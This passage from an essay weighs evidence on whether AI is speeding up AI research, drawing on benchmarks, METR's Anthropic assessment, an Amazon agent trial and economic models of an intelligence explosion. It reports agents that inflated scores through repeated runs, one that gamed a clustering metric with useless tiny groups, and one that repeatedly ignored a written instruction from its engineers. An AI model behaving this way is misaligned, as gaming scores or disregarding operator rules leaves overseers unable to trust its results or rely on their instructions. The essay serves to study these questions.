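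In that example, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The final score gives every language equal weight, but the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher must decide how strictly to filter out junk and how often to repeat the few Zulu pages.

The model being tested describes each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the experimental code, runs it and reports the results. A model therefore gains no advantage from programming skill alone. The 24 human experts worked through the same coding agent. Many had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and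 the test compares models with the best attempt.

Each researcher, whether the expert or a model, could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much of this time two researchers needed to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours and a model reaches 70 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If another model reaches only 60 in its 40 hours, and the expert reached 60 after 10 hours, that model's multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

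A model's overall multiplier is an average over several attempts at each task. Comparisons between a model and an expert stop working when one is far ahead of the other. For example, once a model has passed the expert's best score, its later work can't change the result. *TasteVal* therefore compares the newest models with a slightly older model and converts the result into a comparison with humans.

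The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching in about 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its multiplier.

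Multipliers have also risen faster recently, doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before then. Final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

These two trends are compatible if improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. For example, an expert might score 68 after 20 hours and 70 after 40. A model that is only slightly better at every stage might reach 70 after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, and still finish with only 72. The multiplier is the right measure of how much experimental compute a better researcher saves, but it can overstate the improvement in final results.

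More thinking also seems to reduce the need for some experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a higher multiplier when it used more reasoning, and its highest was in a version that made it keep thinking while it waited for results. In this version, it often predicted a result in advance and decided what would make it stop an experiment early. This version was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the normal version at its highest reasoning setting, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means the difference could be due to chance.

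In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them and the results of earlier ones. A simple baseline guesses that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and the most accurate predictions that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to find it. On small problems like these, ability can therefore partly replace experiments, which affects whether automated researchers would have to wait for know-how to accumulate at its usual pace.

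### Is it really research taste?

*TasteVal* defines research taste as including the choice of which problems are worth solving, but its test doesn't measure this because it supplies the problem. Models do less well on another test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which they choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Their preferences might be wrong, though, since nobody waited to see which proposals led to useful results.

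*TasteVal* also gives researchers an exact score, usually within ten minutes of submitting a solution. In real AI research, people often have to decide for themselves what to measure. When the developers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not worked under these harder conditions, so the models might have compared better with people who had.

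A model classified 540 of the AI agents' official solutions by how much they owed to earlier work, and labelled none as including a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. None of the human solutions included a new component either. About 72% of them combined published techniques, 20% followed known recipes with adjusted settings, and 8% changed a known technique. The tasks evidently reward skilful combination, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little time for anything else.

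This makes it hard to say what a high multiplier measures. A model that has absorbed most of the machine-learning literature may know which techniques are likely to work together, whereas an expert who spent two days reading has to find out by experiment. If so, some of what *TasteVal* calls taste is codified knowledge, and the test can't isolate intelligence. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, since an experienced person's taste is also partly knowledge.

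The experts were still better at the basic skill of telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and tended to test several changes at once, while the experts usually made one change at a time. These habits would matter much more at full scale, where a lucky result can waste months of work, than they do on a single chip.

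### Why the tests disagree

The tests seem to contradict one another, because an agent that plans experiments better than experts should also be able to write a decent paper. The table compares the tests on the features most likely to explain the difference.

| Source | Models | Limit on each attempt | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Papers Don't Tell You* | Opus 4.5 | A maximum number of repairs | Match published results | Average gap of 10% |
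| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 | 3,000 GPU-hours | Invent a method that beats a strong one | At most 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Six days and $3,000, plus chips | Write a publishable paper | Two rejections |
| *TasteVal* | 20 models, up to Opus 5.5 | 40 GPU-hours within 120 hours | Raise a visible score | Best multiplier 2.3 |

Newer models account for only part of the difference. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. It was therefore roughly as good as the best experts at planning experiments, yet it could not write an acceptable paper. Fable 5.1's estimated multiplier was about 1.7, but it gave up on SDPO after a few failures.

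Still, performance levels on any of these tests can go out of date within months. Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. They cannot tell how much better the newest models are at inventing methods, because those models had probably memorised the answer.

The length of the project doesn't explain much either. *TasteVal* allows 120 hours, which was also the deadline in the shadow evaluations before Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth day. The agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst decisions in the first 14 hours and then had time to correct them. Long projects do cause some problems, since the agents gradually forgot instructions such as the paper's length limit. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning.

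A clear goal makes more of a difference, because an agent with a score to raise can try something, see whether it helps and continue from there. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The winning improvements were adjustments to the optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training. Kirgis and colleagues list this among several cases where agents beat a human standard on a task with automatic scoring. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they accepted evidence that an expert would not have accepted.

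But a clear goal isn't enough, because the agents in InnovationEval also had scores to improve. They had to beat a strong method with something new, and their results were compared with unusually successful human research. On TasteVal, by contrast, a good combination of known techniques could beat an expert who had only 40 hours of chip time. Both results make sense if current agents are very good at searching among known techniques when feedback is quick, but much worse at deciding what to look for or at making something work when the first attempts fail.

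How much this holds back AI companies depends on what share of frontier development requires open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from many small improvements to measurable scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing a good paper, but measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

### Missing ability or missing know-how?

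AI agents' lack of know-how is clearest when they try to reproduce papers. The same model did far better with related code, the results of its own test runs and notes on common practice than without them. It was intelligent enough to use this information but could not make up for its absence.

Lack of ability better explains most of the failures in the shadow evaluations. The agents had plenty of time and money left, and their AI reviewer had told them what was wrong with their work. When Kirgis and colleagues ran pilots with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the agents made the same kinds of mistakes but also wrote much worse papers and only skimmed the literature. Reasoning therefore helped without giving the agents any extra information, but it did not fix their main weaknesses.

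Some of this judgement may still come from experience. Researchers learn how much evidence a claim needs partly by having papers rejected, and few of those rejections appear in public text. The experts' habit of measuring random variation first is another borderline case. Textbooks on experiments explain why it matters, so Fable 5.1 almost certainly had the information but lacked the habit, like the Glasgow physicists who had to learn patience from their Russian visitor.

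Neither a lack of intelligence nor a lack of know-how explains the repeated training runs in InnovationEval very well. According to their records, both agents recognised that these runs would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye can't tell whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. If they were cheating, they needed different motives more than intelligence or know-how, and a more capable agent with the same motives might only be harder to catch.

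Fable 5 may have failed with the SDPO paper because it wasn't capable enough or because it lacked know-how that the paper left out. To find out which, testers could repeat the test with the authors' code and records of failed runs added, then run both versions with a more capable model. All the agents would have the paper, so it would no longer matter whether the newer one had memorised it. If the code and records helped more than the better model did, missing know-how would be the larger obstacle, at least for this method.

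## Observations from AI companies

The tests of AI agents leave out the long training runs and open-ended decisions that make up much of a company's research. Companies' experience offers a rough check on the view that individual intelligence limits progress, which predicts that progress will speed up as AI systems take over more of the work. Progress has sped up at Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI was by then writing most of its code.

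### A faster pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

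METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

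The public can see only part of this acceleration because some of the models have not been released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. Including the newest internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

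The index covers tasks with clear answers, where agents do best, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy to distinguish between the newest models. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to reflect their expectations.

### More code than progress

Other measures of what AI does for Anthropic's researchers are much larger than 1.9.

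| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Speed of some training code after a model improved it (April 2026) | 52 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of the help they get from internal models | About 12 times |
| Lines of code per engineer per day (second quarter of 2026) | 8 times |
| Yearly progress on the capability index (since October 2025) | 1.9 times |

The first figure, reported by Tom's Hardware, comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. A year earlier, the best model had made the code only about three times as fast. The figure for lines of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which acknowledges that this count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

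In a note from July, METR (2026) suggested some reasons why. AI may write twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose. It may also produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers might also be writing some of it for fun.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work aren't much more reliable. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the answers were weak evidence. People are also bad at making such estimates. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for productivity claims. By that definition, AI makes staff four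 times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up the AI and instead have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The piece says Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached that point.

Even if researchers really do work several times as fast, progress won't speed up by as much, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

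Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, doubling progress would require about 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. The July note gave this figure as a guess.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, arrived at a much higher figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour must then rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that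 labour must rise about tenfold.

### Was it AI or compute?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That still leaves the compute used for experiments, which a company can increase without using much more to train its released models. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to do this. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, and the company should increase research compute to match. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then rises by a factor of *K*, with 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) due to labour and 45% due to compute. AI would account for only 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

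The same assumption greatly reduces Cotra's estimate. If research compute grew as fast as labour, a two- to threefold rise in both would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic could add compute so easily. It would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers, and if that got steeply more expensive, more of the acceleration would be due to AI. Tadepalli and METR are also answering slightly different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too, even though those ideas would have been much less useful without the chips.

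Some of Anthropic's staff apparently agree. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes one researcher as saying that code is no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still are. The article was written by an AI model, so it is a weak source.

None of these calculations separates ability from know-how. "Labour" in the formulas includes both, and both changed during the year. The newer Claude models may have reasoned better or just known more, and Anthropic's researchers had another year of experience, including some with AI. The doubling shows that more and better research labour was very valuable to Anthropic in 2026, but we can't tell how much of the improvement in that labour came from greater intelligence.

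### What Anthropic kept secret

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Something always limits Anthropic's progress, so METR presumably meant that it saw no obstacle about to stop the current trend. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

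METR reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave much the same reason in a letter and declined to supply the missing material. White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

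If Anthropic is right about the danger, its unpublished results would be useful even to rivals with able staff, capable AI and plenty of chips. That would be evidence that a lack of experimental results and know-how limits those rivals. But a company has commercial reasons to keep its results and know-how secret whether or not they would help anyone much. METR's staff could learn this material from documents and interviews within eleven weeks, without spending years beside an expert, although they and Anthropic's own researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of it. It is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could share but choose not to.

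### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its progress, at least until October. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

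The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from Google's safety report on Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, and the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed a person to contribute or to keep giving guidance.

This looks like evidence for the stock picture, since one input to research grew enormously and progress did not speed up. The simplest explanation is that writing code wasn't the bottleneck at DeepMind. People's attention might have been a bottleneck, given how often they had to step in, and compute might have been one too. GPT-6's failures on some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks show that the company's models also still need experienced people.

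It may also have been too early to see an effect. AI did much less of the coding in April than in September, and a model released in October must depend heavily on earlier work. AI might also have helped without visibly speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed because improvements were getting harder to find.

"Speed-up" has two meanings, which matters when comparing the companies. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's August risk report compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. The central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from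 one of the report's indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International also links it to a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models launched between 13 October and 18 November. These claims needn't contradict the October report. Things may have changed in six weeks, and a lab can release models more often without making more progress per year. AI could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October finding is better evidence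 for the period it covers.

### Twelve weeks of automated research at Amazon

Neither company has published a record of how its agents fail. Engineers on Amazon's book recommendation team kept one in 2026 while running an automated research loop for twelve weeks. 科技行者's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a Chinese article about what an AI researcher could and couldn't learn, describes the trial.

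The engineers started from AutoResearch, a 630-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits training code and runs an experiment. If the score improves, the model keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. In Karpathy's version, each experiment takes five minutes on one chip.

Amazon's team built two systems independently and ran more than 220 experiments. The first system learned which books are similar, so that the shop could recommend them together. Its agent could rewrite the whole training program, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The second system sorted books into groups and subgroups. Its agent could change only the settings and the model's design, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one chip. An experiment on the first system could use about 760 times as much chip time as one on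 the second.

Many of the failures had little to do with ideas. Because of a coding error, the expensive system ran a job meant for eight chips on one, wasting more than ten hours. On the cheap system, 11 experiments in a row ran out of time before a person noticed. The agents did not weigh whether an experiment was worth the resources it used, and they kept making tiny adjustments after an approach had stopped improving.

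The agent on the cheap system also pursued its score too literally. It found that it could raise the score by splitting the books into huge numbers of tiny groups, many with a single book, which made the groups useless. The engineers added limits and a second measure, but in more than 150 experiments the agent never met all three targets at once, which suggests that the targets conflicted.

The team kept a document of progress, rules and known failures for the agents to read. The expensive system saved it online, so each new batch of experiments started with the lessons from earlier ones, accumulated over almost ten weeks. On the cheap system, engineers updated the document by hand. It included a warning that training for 100 passes through the data made the model memorise its examples, and an instruction not to try this again. The agent tried it at least six more times, and in such cases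 would argue that the circumstances were now different.

In Liu's text games, agents lost know-how because their notes left out what mattered. Here the agent disregarded a note that contained exactly the right information. The document did make repeated mistakes less common, but a record of failures helps only to the extent that the agent follows it. An agent that never reconsidered a past failure would also go wrong, because it would keep following old notes after circumstances had changed.

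Two extra agents, both running Claude Opus, helped the expensive system more. One checked the code before each experiment. On its first run, it found 14 hidden faults, including the one that had left seven chips idle, and no later experiment failed because of that kind of error. The other agent gave a few sentences of advice only when progress stalled. After five fruitless rounds, it told the main agent that the problem was how it described the books, not the model, and that it should use information about which books customers buy together. Within three rounds, a customer's next purchase was among the top six recommendations in 5.98% of cases, up from 5.48%.

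That share eventually reached 6.90%, compared with 3.79% for a version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning and 3.73% for an agent that could change only the settings. However, the agents had more time than the engineers, and the successful version got two helpers at the same time as the freedom to rewrite code. The trial therefore can't show which of these mattered most, or whether the useful advice came from better reasoning or from knowing more about recommendation systems.

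The cheap system had no agent to check its code. Instead, it undid changes that failed, which made sense when a failure cost a few dollars at most. Training a leading language model is much more like the expensive system, so knowing in advance what will go wrong should matter far more there.

### What researchers expect to run short

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

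Seventeen of the researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over the research. One thought that a model good enough at coding would be almost good enough at AI research. That view seems too simple, because AI took over most of the coding at DeepMind but people still had to guide nearly all of it.

The researchers expected the bottleneck to move. At first, AI would speed people up but still have to wait for them to supervise it. Once it could carry out whole projects, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove people from the process. They also expected compute to become more valuable. Ten mentioned that a company has to choose between using its chips for customers and for research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that a company would pay human researchers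 $1 million to do.

University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of what the newest models can do, but they may also have a financial stake in the answer. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues chose some because they had written about self-improving AI, so the results don't represent the field.

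Twelve of the researchers thought companies would keep their best research models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. One expected companies to sell only smaller models trained on the output of the best ones, partly because a rival can train its own model on the answers of any model it can use, a practice called distillation.

### How newcomers caught up

New companies provide a natural experiment because they have to get their know-how from elsewhere. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and 19 months later its Grok 3 model was among the best in the world on standard tests. Its founding team had worked at companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. It equipped its data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, then doubled the number. Know-how that arrives with new staff can evidently spread quickly, as it did with the TEA laser. But xAI's founders were also very able,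 and few companies have ever had so much compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company relied mainly on recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, not on people returning from American laboratories. It also had far fewer chips than the leading American AI companies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the model underlying R1 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

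DeepSeek is one of the better cases for the importance of ability, since its staff had not learned to build models inside a leading company. But they did have some know-how to draw on. They could read a large published literature and study open models such as Meta's Llama, and they had trained several models of their own. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning but announced that rewarding the model for good reasoning worked, and worked better with more compute. For an able team, that may have been the most valuable hint. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation. DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's output but acknowledged that its web data probably contained some. Outsiders can't easily settle this argument or the similar one about Buckmaster's mathematics.

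Meta had both chips and experience when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model disappointed many users. Meta spent that summer hiring researchers from its rivals, with pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million in some cases. Companies clearly think a few people can make an enormous difference, but it is unclear from the salaries whether they are paying for talent or know-how.

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters. DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1, so other companies could skip much of the work. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best models that companies sell. This suggests that most of what the leading companies know leaks out or can be rediscovered within months.

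The true gap is probably wider, because the leaders do not sell their strongest models. A gap of the same number of months also represents more progress when progress is faster. At twice the earlier pace, a company six months behind is as far behind as a company trailing by a year was before.

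## Economic models of automated AI research

Anthropic and Google DeepMind added chips and staff in 2026 as well as AI agents, so their records can't show what a much larger supply of AI researchers would achieve if other inputs stayed the same. Economists have built models to answer that question. The models rest on limited data, but they make clear what an intelligence explosion would require.

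### How progress could feed on itself

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Farming and medicine showed similar trends, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

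Automated AI research might expand its own workforce by improving the software that AI researchers run on. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers improve the software enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress would then theoretically become infinite after eight months, though it would reach physical limits first.

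Progress accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, or equivalently, if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles quality. The number of times quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research is called the return to research, and acceleration requires a return above one. The return is about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second.

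The underlying equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

Improvement per year ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is software quality and *R* is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much more research effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the return to research is λ/β.

Progress can be very fast for a while even with a return below one, so a very fast first year would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Forethought calculates that with a return of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would become about 30 times as good within a year.

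### Estimates of the return

Human researchers also improve software, so economists can estimate the return from the past. Forethought collected these figures:

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

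Forethought gave the most weight to image recognition, where the return was likely between 0.8 and 2.4. It then raised its estimate because the figures leave out entirely new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, each of which it thought might double the return. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4, which it cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a fast-growing supply of compute. All these adjustments are judgements, and the final range is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

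The measurements also have problems. The figure for image recognition concerns the compute needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Researchers are also hard to count. For example, language models rely on a technique inspired by work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for progress.

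Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, raised this objection and produced new estimates for three fields of AI, with central figures from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate a tenfold speed-up. But Ho and Whitfill have little faith in the model itself, because economists developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by thousands.

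### Experiments as a second input

The standard model also has only one input, research effort. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a new copy of an AI researcher doesn't come with its own chips. A common way to include this is the formula

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

where *Y* is research output, *L* is research labour, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *a* is the weight given to labour. The exponent *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1, they replace each other perfectly. The further *r* falls below zero, the more the scarcer input holds back the whole.

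The next table is purely illustrative. It shows the factor by which research output grows as labour increases, with *a* set to 0.5 and compute held fixed.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses the case of −0.2 and likewise puts the maximum at about 30.

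The highest result in the table is only 2.4 times the lowest with ten times the labour, but more than 130 times the lowest with 1,000 times the labour. Companies' experience with moderate help from AI is therefore weak evidence of what a million AI researchers could do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *r* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The companies did so to a degree that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

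Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. This time they found that labour could not substitute for experiments at all. If that is right, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

The second estimate is especially shaky. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, even though the estimate is supposed to show how companies respond when that number changes. The assumption also looks badly wrong for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of the company's research compute that year.

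Still, the second version addresses the more important question of whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. A laboratory that could run ten full-size trials a year could still run only ten. If small trials are enough, better algorithms let researchers run more and more of them on the same chips.

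One argument against a strongly negative *r* is that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously over the years, and neither input has halted progress. This is fairly convincing for raw compute, but less so for experiments of nearly full size, because companies kept making their largest models larger.

Many economists use the middle case, *r* = 0, as Greenblatt did in his formula for Anthropic's progress. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at a company like OpenAI. In the middle case, this cuts the return from adding labour alone to about a third of its original value, and all their central estimates fall below one. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, each doubling of software quality takes 24% less time than the last, but after Ho and Whitfill's correction it takes 46% more. The same historical data can imply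 an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much experiments matter. Forethought's later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, does include a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

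Tadepalli's model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. Acceleration needs both to improve. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. In Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. Benjamin Jones, who described the burden of knowledge, has a similar model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In it, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

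From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above one, but the estimates are so uncertain that only 49% of the simulations ended in an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. So the tighter limit seems to be how much AI labour the chips can supply, while AI is learning new tasks quickly enough.

That conclusion relies on the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has been growing fast. Tadepalli converts this length into the share of research tasks AI can do. But a short task can be hard to automate if it depends on something nobody has written down, and such tasks may not follow the trend. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

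In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress can keep accelerating without more staff or compute only if each point a company's AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases the research the company gets done by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Companies could measure whether they meet this threshold.

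Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after models had improved by roughly 16 points. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated their productivity. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and newer models seem to add more per point than older ones did. The result doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, because Anthropic's compute was also growing.

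### A million researchers at once

No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. Yet in the standard model, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) corrects this by adding "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as the software that runs teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

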